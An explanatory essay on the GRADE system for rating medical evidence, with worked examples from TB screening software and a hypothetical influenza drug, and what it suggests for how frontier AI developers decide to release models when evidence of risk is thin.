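# What medical evidence grading can teach decisions to deploy AI when evidence is thin

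## Background: two ways of deciding whether a technology is ready

GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation, is the most widely used system for rating medical evidence and the recommendations based on it. Guideline panels, groups of experts who advise doctors and health ministries on care, use it to decide how much to trust the research on a treatment or test and what to recommend. Some panels have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI) products whose inner workings they could not inspect, including software that scores chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis (TB) and software that highlights polyps during a colonoscopy.

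Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, make a related decision about whether each finished model is ready for the public. They too decide on incomplete evidence, but each company has largely written its own procedure, and these procedures are all fairly new.

### Why medicine grades its evidence

Doctors cannot read every trial, so they rely on guidelines, and they need to know which recommendations are based on good trials and which on habit. In 1979, the Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination made one of the first attempts to mark the difference. Atkins, Eccles and colleagues (2004) describe its system in *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations*. The task force counted randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, as good evidence. It counted studies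 that only observe patients as fair evidence, and expert opinion as poor. The strength of a recommendation then followed directly from the level of evidence behind it.

Atkins and colleagues argue that this scheme was too simple. It didn't settle whether a small, badly designed trial still counted as good evidence, or how to grade several trials that contradicted one another or an observational finding so striking that nobody doubted it. It also had no place for explicitly weighing benefits against harms and costs. Other organisations wrote their own schemes, and by 2000 there were at least 40. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* reports that a US government review considered that many. A doctor who read a "grade B" recommendation therefore had to check which scheme it came from to know what the grade meant.

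According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, the group formed that year as an informal collaboration of people who wanted to fix this. Its members started by appraising existing systems. Twelve assessors scored six prominent ones on twelve criteria, such as clarity and whether two users would reach the same grade. The assessors agreed poorly with one another, and most had helped to develop one of the systems under review, so the scores deserve little weight. In a more productive discussion afterwards, they concluded that all six systems had important shortcomings, and that a guideline should present its judgement of the evidence separately from its judgement of the balance between benefits and harms.

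The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) calls that separation the "defining feature" of the system. A GRADE panel first rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Certainty means how sure one can be that the true effect lies close to the estimate, or on one side of a threshold that matters. The panel then makes a strong or conditional recommendation for or against an intervention. A recommendation is strong if the panel thinks nearly all informed people in that situation would want it followed. A conditional recommendation, which some guidelines call "weak", depends on the setting, on people's values or on resources.

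The strength of a recommendation does not always match the certainty of the evidence, and Schünemann and colleagues give an example of a mismatch in each direction. Several randomised trials show with high certainty that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy prolongs life in a certain kind of inoperable lung cancer. But the average gain is a few months, chemotherapy has its own harms and burdens, and patients may reasonably differ over whether the gain is worth them, so a panel may well make only a weak recommendation. For severe infection, no randomised trial has compared giving antibiotics quickly with delaying them, and the observational evidence is rated as low certainty. A panel would still be very likely to make a strong recommendation for prompt treatment, because the benefits clearly outweigh the downsides for most patients.

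So a panel can recommend action when the rating is low, or decline to when it is high. The rating records how much the panel knew when it decided. Both the rating and the recommendation require judgment. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* acknowledges that two people who assess the same evidence might reasonably rate it differently. *How Evidence-Based Are the Recommendations in Evidence-Based Guidelines?* (McAlister, van Diepen and colleagues, 2007) notes that guideline bodies often disagree about the same condition even when they cite the same trials.

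More than 120 organisations now endorse or use GRADE, by the working group's count. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) introduces a condensed version of the method because two decades of separate papers had left users with guidance that was partly out of date and poorly organised.

### Judging a screening test

GRADE covers tests as well as treatments, and most of the AI products that panels have examined are tests or aids to testing. One example is TB screening software, which gives each digital X-ray a numerical score for abnormality, according to the *Summary of the evidence and rationale* from the World Health Organization (WHO). The user chooses a threshold, and anyone whose X-ray scores above it goes on to further testing.

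Researchers measure the software's accuracy by comparing its results with a reference standard, the best accepted way of establishing who has the disease. For TB, this is usually a laboratory test of sputum, the mucus that people cough up from their lungs. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the software clears.

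Salindri, Bampi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an ultra-portable X-ray system with automated interpretation*, screened men in a large Brazilian prison, whether or not they had symptoms. Each man gave sputum and had a chest X-ray, which the program LunitTB scored from 0 to 100. The results for 3,399 men at a threshold score of 42.8 are as follows.

| | TB on the reference standard | No TB on the reference standard | Total |
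|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 42.8 | 123 (true positives) | 976 (false positives) | 1,099 |
| Score of 42.8 or below | 16 (false negatives) | 2,284 (true negatives) | 2,300 |
| Total | 139 | 3,260 | 3,399 |

Sensitivity is 123 out of 139, or 88.5%. Specificity is 2,284 out of 3,260, or 70%, because Salindri and colleagues chose the cutoff score of 42.8 to meet one of WHO's benchmarks for a screening test.

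Only one flagged man in nine had TB, but the next step for a flagged man is just a sputum test, and the prison would have needed 1,099 individual tests instead of 3,399. The 16 missed cases are the more serious error, since a missed man goes untreated and may infect others. But the count alone can mislead, because the software flagged all 47 men with medium or high bacterial loads, who are probably the most likely to pass TB on, and the men it missed had little or no detectable TB on the rapid laboratory test.

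The share of flagged people who are healthy depends heavily on how common the disease is. If the sensitivity and specificity from the prison held in a population where 0.5% of people had TB, instead of 4.1%, about one in 68 flagged people would have it. WHO's *Choosing an algorithm for a screening programme* therefore advises that specificity matters more as the disease becomes rarer.

The threshold is also a choice, with serious drawbacks in either direction. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, screened 52,835 people in Uganda with a different program, which scores from 0 to 1. By their estimate, lowering the threshold from the manufacturer's 0.5 to 0.1 raised sensitivity from 79.1% to 89.9% but lowered specificity from 94.8% to 83.6%, so the share of people without TB who would go for needless testing roughly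 tripled. Choosing between these thresholds for the same software depends on how many missed cases a health service will accept to spare its laboratories, which an accuracy study cannot determine.

These figures are also less certain than they look. Sung and colleagues did not request sputum from people who scored below 0.1, so they had to assume a TB rate for that group. Their main assumption was one in a thousand. If the rate was three in a thousand, sensitivity at the lower threshold falls from 89.9% to 74.5%. Measured accuracy also depends on the reference standard. Salindri and colleagues summarised accuracy across all thresholds on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. LunitTB scored 0.93 when a case of TB had to be positive on both laboratory methods, and 0.84 when a positive result on either was enough.

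Results from one setting also generalize poorly to others. *Diagnosing asymptomatic tuberculosis* describes a pooled analysis of five South African studies in which a third program had a specificity of only 44.9% at 90% sensitivity. WHO (2021) considered evidence of this kind, made a conditional recommendation in favour of such software, and rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

### How a frontier model reaches the public

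For a frontier model, the developer does most of the work that medicine divides between researchers, manufacturers and panels. It tests the model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. It may also run uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model, and invite outsiders to test the model before release. It then compares the results with its own safety framework, a document that says which capabilities would be dangerous and what the company would do about them. An internal body or the company's leadership decides whether to release the model. At release, the developer publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

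Companies differ a good deal in how much of this outline they follow. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine of them using evidence gathered up to early June 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's letter grades, the best of which was a C+, reflect the views of seven reviewers who chose their own weights. Its findings on who has the power to decide are more useful here than the grades. OpenAI's leadership could override the company's Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body, if any, could halt a deployment without the executives. xAI had no procedure connecting a breach of its risk thresholds to a decision about deployment, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had published no framework.

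A company can also rewrite its own framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger threshold. Governments sometimes intervene. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 on national security grounds, but the company had already decided to release the model and had made it public days earlier.

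### Why the evidence is thin in both cases

Evidence is thin when a panel would rate its certainty low or very low for the outcomes that matter most to the decision. Schünemann and colleagues use "low certainty" to mean that the research gives some indication of the likely effect, but the true effect may well differ by enough to change the decision. "Very low certainty" means the research gives no reliable indication.

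Evidence can be thin even when there is a lot of it. Sung and colleagues screened more than 50,000 people, but their accuracy figures cannot show whether screening with the software reduces deaths from TB. The evidence for most new tests has the same limitation. Schünemann and colleagues point out that even an accurate test is useless if it does not improve anything patients care about. The best way to find out whether it does is to randomise people to the new test or the old one, treat them according to the result and compare how they fare. Researchers have done this with a blood test for heart failure in emergency departments. Patients who had the test spent less time in hospital, their care cost less, and they did not die more often.

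A panel usually has only accuracy studies, so it must infer how a test affects patients, and it can infer wrongly. CT scans miss fewer kidney and ureter stones than an older X-ray method. But the extra stones CT finds are smaller and more likely to pass without treatment, so it is uncertain how much patients benefit from the greater accuracy. Even good accuracy studies therefore typically provide only low-certainty evidence for a recommendation.

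A new frontier model has the same gap between what its testers measure and what the decision is about. They test it in conditions they devised, but the decision concerns what will happen after release, when very large numbers of people use it for their own purposes. Before release, only the company and its chosen testers have used the model, so there is no record of harm or benefit to consult. The model also lacks a good equivalent of the sputum test. A laboratory can more or less establish whether a particular prisoner has TB, but nobody can check in the same way whether a model would enable a particular attacker to build a weapon, and for the worst harms nobody should want to. A developer can therefore publish a very long system card and still have thin evidence on the outcomes people fear most.

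Medicine has an agreed way, called GRADE, to state how thin its evidence is and then to decide anyway. Health policy has had it for a quarter of a century, whereas AI policy's methods for certifying that evidence is credible and for combining conflicting findings are still at an early stage. Some of the medical experience is probably useful to people who must decide whether to release a frontier model. Some of it probably won't apply, because GRADE was developed for treatments and tests that stay the same long enough for researchers to study them, and whose harms fall mainly on the patients who use them.

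## Rating how certain the evidence is

A GRADE rating comes from a fixed series of judgements. Usually a guideline panel makes them, or a team writing a systematic review, which is a study that collects all the research on one question. The panel or team records each judgement and the reason for it, so a reader who disagrees with the final rating can find the step they would have taken differently. The fullest recent account of the steps is Core GRADE, the condensed version of the method, published as seven papers in the *BMJ* in 2025.

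### Framing the question

The raters begin with a question that specifies the population, intervention, comparator and outcomes, a structure Guyatt (2025) calls PICO in *Core GRADE 1*. The exact wording matters because a study can be good evidence on one question and poor evidence on a very similar one.

Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 5*, give the example of a trial that invited some of its more than 84,000 participants in Norway, Poland and Sweden to a screening colonoscopy. The invitation cut the risk of bowel cancer by 18%, or about 2 cases per 1,000 people over ten years. This is direct evidence for a health minister who wants to know what a programme of invitations would achieve, but indirect evidence for a patient deciding whether to have a colonoscopy, because many of those invited never came (in Poland only a third did). A second analysis, of the Norwegian data,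 estimated that attending cuts the risk by 45%, or about 6 cases per 1,000. That estimate is more direct evidence for the patient, but it has a higher risk of bias.

Raters also have to say whether they are asking about a cause. Brignardello-Petersen and Guyatt (2024), in *Assessing the certainty of the evidence in systematic reviews*, discuss a review of six observational studies in which people who ate breakfast cereal were 15% less likely to die. The studies provide very low certainty evidence that eating cereal prevents death, but moderate certainty evidence that cereal eaters tend to live longer, for whatever reason.

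The panel then ranks the outcomes by how much they matter to patients. The *GRADE Handbook* uses a scale from 1 to 9, where outcomes scoring 7 or more are critical to the decision and those scoring 4 to 6 are important but not critical. Each of these outcomes gets its own certainty rating, and the GRADE Working Group requires the list to include harms as well as benefits.

Finally, the raters choose a threshold. They can ask whether there is any effect at all, or whether the effect is at least as large as the minimal important difference, the smallest change patients would consider important. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025) allow either in *Core GRADE 2*, but note that the second often makes the result easier to interpret. The second threshold also requires a value judgement about how much benefit is enough.

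### Where a rating starts and what moves it

Randomised trials start at high certainty. Observational studies of a treatment start at low, because people who get the treatment usually differ from people who don't, and statistical adjustment can't remove every difference. Brignardello-Petersen and Guyatt say more generally that evidence starts at high if it comes from the type of study best suited to the question. The question about association doesn't need a randomised trial, so the cereal studies were rated much higher on it.

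Some harms are an exception. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study, with no comparison group, of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy. Within 30 days, 1.64 per 1,000 were hospitalized with bleeding and 0.85 per 1,000 with a perforated bowel. These events almost never happen to people who have not had a colonoscopy, so the study still provides high-certainty evidence of harm.

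Raters can lower the rating from its starting level for five reasons, usually by one level for each, or by two if the problem is very serious.

**Risk of bias** covers flaws in how researchers ran the studies, such as doctors knowing which patients got the drug. Raters lower the rating if flawed studies dominate the pooled result. If sound studies provide enough evidence, raters compare their results with those of the flawed studies. In trials of steroids for pneumonia, steroids shortened the hospital stay by 1 day in the sound trials and by 4.4 days in the flawed ones, so the reviewers used only the sound trials and did not lower the rating. When the results agree, Guyatt and colleagues advise using all the studies without lowering the rating, because the flaws may not have caused any bias.

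**Inconsistency** means that studies disagree and nobody knows why. Some of the cereal studies found fewer deaths among cereal eaters and others found more, so the raters lowered the certainty of the evidence by one level. If the disagreement has a credible explanation, such as a drug working only in younger patients, the raters rate each group separately. *Core GRADE 3* (2025) sets fairly strict criteria for accepting such an explanation, including whether researchers predicted the difference and its direction in advance and whether the comparison comes from within trials.

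**Indirectness** is a mismatch between the patients, treatment, comparator or outcome that researchers studied and those the decision concerns. According to *Core GRADE 5*, differences between patients seldom matter much, because a treatment's relative effect is usually similar across groups. Surrogate outcomes, which are measures that stand in for what people care about, matter far more. In advanced kidney disease, for example, evidence based on blood calcium and phosphate is rated down two levels of certainty because they are such a poor guide to fractures, whereas evidence based on bone density may be rated down only one.

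**Imprecision** is the effect of chance. Researchers express it as a 95% confidence interval, the range in which the true effect plausibly lies. If the interval crosses the chosen threshold, raters lower the rating. They usually lower it by two levels if the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. A review of lower steroid doses for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, found 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. Even if those trials were otherwise sound, the evidence that lower doses save lives is of low certainty.

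**Publication bias** arises when studies go unpublished because of their results. Guyatt and colleagues describe an investigation of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if positive. Raters can't see missing studies, so they have to rely on warning signs, such as a set of small trials all funded by industry.

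Raters can also raise a rating, mainly for sound observational studies. One reason is a large effect, which hidden differences between groups rarely produce by themselves. Raters consider adding one level if the treatment at least doubles or halves the risk, and two if it changes the risk more than fivefold. The odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for babies who slept on their backs, which justifies adding one level.

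Another reason to raise the rating is a dose-response pattern, in which more of the treatment produces more of the effect, but such a pattern can mislead. Several studies found that the more coffee people drank, the more often they got pancreatic cancer. The cause was smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee. The last reason is confounding that makes the effect look smaller. If doctors gave a drug mainly to their sickest patients, and those patients still did better than the rest, the drug's benefit is probably larger than it appears.

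### A worked example

Suppose a panel is comparing a hypothetical antiviral drug with usual care for adults in hospital with severe influenza. The panel rates two outcomes as critical, death within 30 days and kidney failure, and decides that the smallest difference that would matter for either is 10 per 1,000 patients.

Four randomised trials enrolled 4,000 patients, half of whom got the drug. In the usual-care group 200 of 2,000 died, or 10%. In the drug group 160 of 2,000 died, or 8%. The risk ratio is therefore 0.08 ÷ 0.10 = 0.80. To keep the arithmetic simple, the calculation below treats the four trials as one. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

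√(1/160 − 1/2,000 + 1/200 − 1/2,000) ≈ 0.101

and the 95% confidence interval comes from dividing and multiplying 0.80 by e^(1.96 × 0.101), which is about 1.22. That gives a range from 0.66 to 0.98. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 would otherwise die, the drug would prevent 20 deaths, and the interval runs from 34 prevented to 2.

The estimate of 20 is above the threshold of 10, so the panel rates its certainty that the drug prevents an important number of deaths. The rating starts at high because the evidence comes from trials. The panel lowers it to moderate for imprecision because the interval around the estimate extends below 10. It then lowers the rating to low for risk of bias because, in trials that carry 70% of the weight, doctors could find out which group the next patient would join and could have steered healthier patients towards the drug. The rating stays at low because the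 trials agree with one another, their patients resemble the panel's, and no registered trial is missing.

For kidney failure, the trials reported only a sharp rise in a blood marker, which occurred in 30 patients on the drug and 20 on usual care. That is 5 more per 1,000, with an interval from 1 fewer to 16 more. Because 5 is below the threshold, the panel rates how certain it is that the drug makes little or no difference. It lowers the rating for imprecision and risk of bias, as before, and also for indirectness, because a rise in a blood marker is not kidney failure. The panel records this in an evidence profile.

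| Outcome | Studies | Effect per 1,000 patients (95% interval) | Reasons for lowering | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 4 randomised trials, 4,000 patients | 20 fewer (34 fewer to 2 fewer) | Imprecision, risk of bias | Low |
| Kidney failure, inferred from a blood marker | 4 randomised trials, 4,000 patients | 5 more (1 fewer to 16 more) | Imprecision, risk of bias, indirectness | Very low |

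The overall rating is the lowest rating of any critical outcome, on the reasoning that a recommendation is only as secure as the least certain evidence it depends on. Here the overall rating is very low. If the panel had ranked kidney failure as important but not critical, the overall rating for the same trials would be low.

The choice of threshold affects the rating just as much. If the panel considered even one death per 1,000 worth preventing, the interval for deaths would no longer cross the threshold and that rating would rise to moderate. In a real example from *Core GRADE 2*, trials of steroids for pneumonia show 29 fewer deaths per 1,000, with an interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. Raters lower the rating if they set the threshold at 10 deaths but not if they set it at 5, because the interval includes effects smaller than 10 but none smaller than 5.

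The conclusion can reverse for patients at lower risk. If 20 in 1,000 would die without the hypothetical drug, the same risk ratio means 4 fewer deaths per 1,000, with an interval from 7 fewer to less than 1 fewer. Because that whole interval is below 10 fewer deaths, the panel would have moderate certainty that the drug makes no important difference to deaths in these patients. From the same trials, it had low certainty of an important benefit in sicker patients.

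Small trials that show very large effects need one more check. Suppose 10 of 100 untreated patients died, but only 1 of 100 treated patients did. The interval, from 99 to 23 fewer deaths per 1,000, is far from the threshold. But treatments rarely cut deaths by 90%, and Guyatt and colleagues note that attempts to repeat such early results often fail. They therefore compare the number of patients with the number a single well-planned trial would need to detect a modest effect. Detecting a drop in the death rate from 10% to 7.5% would take about 4,000 patients. A trial of 200 is so far short of this that raters would probably lower the rating by two levels.

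### Tests and models

A panel assessing a medical test has to rate both the test's accuracy and the effect of testing on patients' health, and the two ratings can differ widely.

Accuracy studies don't need randomisation. If researchers give both the test and the reference standard to people whose diagnosis is in doubt, the evidence starts at high, because this is the right design for the question. The same five reasons for lowering the rating apply. For instance, in the Ugandan study of TB screening software, people with low scores didn't get sputum tests, which is a source of bias.

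Imprecision is easier to judge when raters convert sensitivity and specificity into numbers of people. In the Brazilian prison, the software missed 16 of the 139 men with TB. That is about 5 missed cases for every 1,000 men screened, with a range of roughly 3 to 7 based on a 95% interval for the sensitivity. A panel would lower the rating if it were willing to accept only 6 missed cases, but not if it would accept up to 10. Methodologists are still revising this part of GRADE. Cochrane (2025), the international network that produces systematic reviews, lists a paper on imprecision in test accuracy among its group's recent guidance.

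A test's accuracy is only a surrogate outcome for patients' health, so raters lower the rating for indirectness. They lower it by one or two levels, depending on how well other research supports each link between the test result and the patient's health. With CT scans for kidney stones, for example, the uncertain link is whether the extra stones the scans find need treatment.

Researchers sometimes use a model to join the links, combining measurements with assumptions to estimate something nobody has observed, such as deaths prevented over 30 years. GRADE applies the same five reasons to a model's output, but raters have to examine both the certainty of the inputs and the credibility of the model's structure. The output can't be more certain than the inputs that most affect it. Its confidence interval may also be too narrow, because modellers often fix an uncertain quantity at a single value.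 The Ugandan accuracy figures were partly modelled, since they depended heavily on an assumed rate of TB among the low scorers.

Guyatt and colleagues leave models based on surrogates out of Core GRADE because they expect them to add little rigour. That seems reasonable for comparisons of two drugs, where the panel can simply lower the certainty rating. It is less convincing for screening, where the benefits may come decades later and a panel without a model still has to guess their size.

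### What Core GRADE leaves out

Core GRADE is also limited to comparisons of one intervention with one alternative, and mostly uses an individual patient's perspective. Earlier guidance let raters say whether an effect was trivial, small, moderate or large, which required three thresholds for benefit and three for harm. Core GRADE keeps only the thresholds for any effect and for an important effect, because users found the others difficult and gained little from them. Raters classify each study as at either low or high risk of bias. They can still raise a rating for a large effect or a dose-response pattern, but no longer for opposing confounding.

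These simplifications are sensible, but they leave two current versions of the method. A group of GRADE methodologists developed Core GRADE, and the GRADE Working Group has not formally endorsed it. The working group still requires raters to consider opposing confounding and discourages "modified GRADE approaches". It has also released a new official manual, the GRADE Book, which Cochrane describes as making major changes based on decision thresholds. GRADE was meant to solve a worse form of this problem, but readers of a GRADE rating may still need to check which version the raters used.

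### Whether raters agree

If two competent people rate the same evidence differently, their ratings depend partly on who is rating. *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013) reports the test most favourable to GRADE. Ten students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group rated the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. On a scale where 1 is perfect reliability, the students scored 0.31 by impression and 0.66 with GRADE. The working group's members were no more reliable than the students by impression, scoring 0.27, but scored 0.72 with GRADE.

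The improvement is large, though some of it may come from looking at the same evidence a second time. Everyone had also just completed two training exercises, and several of the investigators had helped to develop GRADE. Combining the independent ratings of four people raised reliability further, to 0.84 for the students and 0.79 for the members, but having pairs discuss the evidence and agree on a rating did not improve it.

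Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, got worse results when they applied GRADE to three large reviews from their own research centre. Two experienced reviewers independently rated each review, making 111 assessments. The table gives their agreement as kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa can't be calculated where one reviewer gave every item the same rating, so the table instead gives the percentage of assessments on which they agreed.

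| | Infant lung infection (48 studies) | Shoulder tendon tears (66 studies) | Pain after hip fracture (75 studies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Directness | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall rating | 0.44 | 58% | 0.18 |

Reviewers consistently disagreed about precision, even though it looks like the most mechanical of the judgements. Hartling and colleagues found that reviewers struggled when nobody had pooled the studies, because they had no single interval to compare with a threshold, and that many clinical fields had no accepted threshold. Risk of bias was hardest to judge for studies without randomisation. The reviewers wondered why a careful study that follows patients forward in time should start at the same level as a crude before-and-after comparison. They also disagreed about when to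 use the lowest rating, "very low", which some reserved for cases with no evidence at all.

Core GRADE addresses part of this by having reviewers set the threshold at the start and providing flow charts for the judgements they found difficult. It still leaves room for discretion, and some of its advice has raters reason backwards from the conclusion. *Core GRADE 2* suggests that raters who can't decide whether to lower the rating once or twice for imprecision consider whether "likely" or "may" better describes the result. Clarity Research's *Core GRADE*, a page of answers to users' questions, gives several combinations of reasons for reaching a rating of very low in a case where the evidence seems to deserve it. This advice openly reflects how experts think, but it means the reasons in an evidence profile are sometimes justifications for a judgement the raters had already made.

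### Whether the ratings predict anything

Raters could agree perfectly and still be wrong. If their ratings are accurate, later research should overturn results rated high-certainty less often than those rated low-certainty.

Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The predictive validity of quality of evidence grades*. They took large bodies of evidence that Cochrane reviewers had rated high and checked estimates from less complete evidence against those results. In the government report of the same study, *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (2015), pairs of researchers rated 17 of 160 bodies of evidence high, 68 moderate, 51 low and 24 very low. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.56.

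The ratings were poor predictors of whether an estimate would remain stable. On a measure where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.56 and 0.58, depending on how close an estimate had to stay to count as stable. Gartlehner and colleagues had also surveyed people who write and use systematic reviews about how often they expected results at each level to hold up. Only estimates rated moderate held up about as often as expected. Those rated high held up less often, and those rated low or very low held up considerably more often.

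The study probably makes low ratings look more pessimistic than they are. It included only questions that researchers eventually answered with high certainty, so it excludes treatments whose promising early results were followed by unresolved conflicts between trials. It also had only 17 high ratings, a small number for judging the top of the scale. Stability also differs from what raters now say they are rating, since an estimate can fall from 40 deaths prevented to 15, a big change, and remain above a threshold of 10.

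Even so, the four levels are not probabilities. A low rating is a good indication that the evidence has specific weaknesses, which the profile names, but a much worse guide to whether the estimate will turn out to be wrong.

### The objection about mechanisms

Some philosophers of medicine object that GRADE undervalues evidence about mechanisms, or how a treatment produces its effect. GRADE gives laboratory studies no starting level of their own and does not count a well-understood mechanism as a reason to raise a rating. Yet people routinely rely on mechanisms to decide whether a correlation is causal and whether a result will carry over to different patients. *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, which compares GRADE with older ways of judging causes, notes that critics have also questioned starting randomised trials at a higher level than other studies.

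GRADE's defenders reply that reasoning from mechanisms has a bad record. Early in the covid-19 pandemic, doctors had indirect reasons to think hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin would help, and Guyatt and colleagues call the resulting enthusiasm "misguided". Treatments with a sound biological rationale that improve a surrogate outcome often fail to make patients live longer or feel better. Guyatt and colleagues therefore call mechanistic reasoning "less secure" than direct evidence from patients.

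But they do use it, under the heading of indirectness. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from covid-19, and WHO recommended them. The virus then changed, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralised the new variants much less well. No trial had tested the drugs against those variants, but the WHO panel decided that the original trials had become very indirect evidence and made strong recommendations against the drugs.

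The objectors can fairly say that laboratory evidence outweighed randomised trials here, but the case doesn't support giving evidence about mechanisms the same weight for a drug as against it. A drug works only if every step between the dose and the patient's recovery works, including steps nobody has thought of, so knowing that one step works is weak evidence of benefit. Good evidence that a step fails can justify abandoning the drug, because one failure is enough to stop it working. GRADE's treatment of mechanisms is defensible on those grounds, though the rules would be clearer if they stated this asymmetry.

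The antibody panel could also rely on a laboratory test that isolated the step in question. A panel judging software whose inner workings it can't inspect rarely has anything similar. If the software or the patients change, the panel may have to measure accuracy again to find out whether the old figures still hold.

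## From a rating to a recommendation

The panel in the influenza example rated the overall certainty of the evidence very low, but it still has to tell hospitals whether to use the drug. GRADE's tool for this step is the Evidence-to-Decision framework, a list of criteria on which the panel records its judgements. Without such a structure, decision makers may neglect some factors or give others too much emphasis, according to *Users' experiences with an interactive Evidence to Decision (iEtD) framework*.

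### The criteria

*Evidence‐to‐Decision Frameworks* lists the criteria, which vary a little between versions for treatments, tests, insurance coverage and public health. The panel first judges whether the problem is a priority, then how large the desirable and undesirable effects are. On a form from JSICM, the Japanese intensive care society, that compares the drugs dopamine and adrenaline, the panel can rate each of these two kinds of effect as trivial, small, moderate or large, or answer "varies" or "don't know". The panel takes the certainty of the evidence directly from the evidence profile.

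The panel next considers values, meaning how much patients care about each outcome and how much patients differ in this. It can then judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms. The remaining criteria are resource use, equity, acceptability and feasibility. If the influenza drug needed five days of infusion by trained nurses, for instance, a panel might find it affordable in a city hospital but impossible in a rural one, and would have to ask whether recommending it would widen the gap between the two.

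These criteria don't all carry the same weight. WHO says four factors mainly determine the strength of a recommendation: certainty, values, the balance of benefits and harms, and resources. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) instead lists cost with feasibility, acceptability and equity as secondary considerations, which matter more to someone deciding for a population than to an individual patient.

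Two panels can therefore read the same evidence and disagree without either making a mistake. *GRADE guidelines* (Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues, 2013) describes two panels that used the same trial comparing aspirin with clopidogrel, a more expensive drug that also prevents clots. The stroke panel recommended clopidogrel because it put a high value on a small reduction in strokes and a low value on saving money. The panel on disease of the leg arteries recommended aspirin because it put a high value on avoiding large expenditures for small gains. Each panel stated its values next to its recommendation, so readers with different values could see which drug to choose.

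Values can also affect how sure a panel is that a treatment does more good than harm. In *Defining certainty of net benefit*, Alper, Oettgen and colleagues propose a way to calculate this certainty. The panel multiplies each effect by the importance of the outcome, adds the results, and checks whether the interval around the total includes zero. The GRADE Working Group published the method as a concept for discussion, not as guidance.

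In the influenza example, the drug prevented 20 deaths per 1,000 patients (interval 2 to 34) and caused perhaps 5 extra cases of kidney failure (interval 1 fewer to 16 more). Suppose patients consider kidney failure half as bad as death. The net benefit is 20 − (0.5 × 5) = 17.5, in units equivalent to one death prevented. If both intervals are treated as symmetrical and the two effects as independent, the standard errors are about 8.2 for deaths and 0.5 × 4.3 for kidney failure, and the interval for the total is

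17.5 ± 1.96 × √(8.2² + 2.2²) ≈ 1 to 34

which excludes zero. If patients consider kidney failure as bad as death, the net benefit falls to 15 and the interval runs from −3 to 33, so the drug might do more harm than good. The trials and their ratings are identical in both cases. Alper and colleagues would still lower the certainty for the trials' other flaws, but the calculation shows how much can depend on a number that no trial supplies.

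### What each recommendation asks of people

Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of a recommendation is a continuum, but GRADE divides it into four categories (strong or conditional, for or against) so that each can have a practical meaning. Their example of a strong recommendation is folate before and during pregnancy. It prevents catastrophic defects of the brain and spine, costs little and has no proven adverse effects, so practically every informed woman would take it. For a conditional recommendation, they give the example of chemotherapy after surgery for early breast cancer, which most women would choose but an appreciable number would decline because of the side effects.

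A conditional recommendation leaves the patient with a real choice, which changes the clinician's job. With folate, the clinician's time is better spent helping women get the tablets and remember to take them, but with chemotherapy the clinician should spend it explaining the options, perhaps with a formal decision aid.

The difference is larger for policymakers. They can adopt a strong recommendation as policy in most situations and judge hospitals by whether they follow it. A conditional recommendation needs debate among the people it affects, and regions may reasonably adopt different policies. A health service would be wrong to penalise a hospital for low uptake of a conditional recommendation, but it could check whether patients were properly informed.

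The strength of a recommendation does not determine its priority. The body that writes England's guidelines recommended a particular metal nail for one kind of hip fracture, but gave the recommendation low priority because most surgeons already used that nail.

Many panels avoid the word "weak" because readers confuse a weak recommendation with weak evidence, or think they can ignore the recommendation. Changing the words may not help much. Andrews and colleagues report a randomised trial of three pairs of phrases, such as "we recommend" and "we suggest", in which no pair was clearly better at conveying the strength of a recommendation.

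### The other verdicts

Sometimes a panel does not want to recommend for or against a treatment. It may think the evidence is too poor for anything but speculation, or that the benefits and harms are too closely balanced. Occasionally the options differ so much that it is not useful to think about an average patient. For example, adults with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, can have a transplant that may cure them but carries a risk of early death of about a third, or continue with transfusions and an uncertain prognosis.

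Andrews and colleagues nonetheless encourage panels to make a recommendation. Clinicians have told the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening, that they are frustrated when it doesn't make one. They must still advise their patients, and they will rarely study the evidence as thoroughly as the panel did. So a panel should usually make a conditional recommendation. If it makes none, it should say whether the evidence was poor or the benefits and harms were closely balanced.

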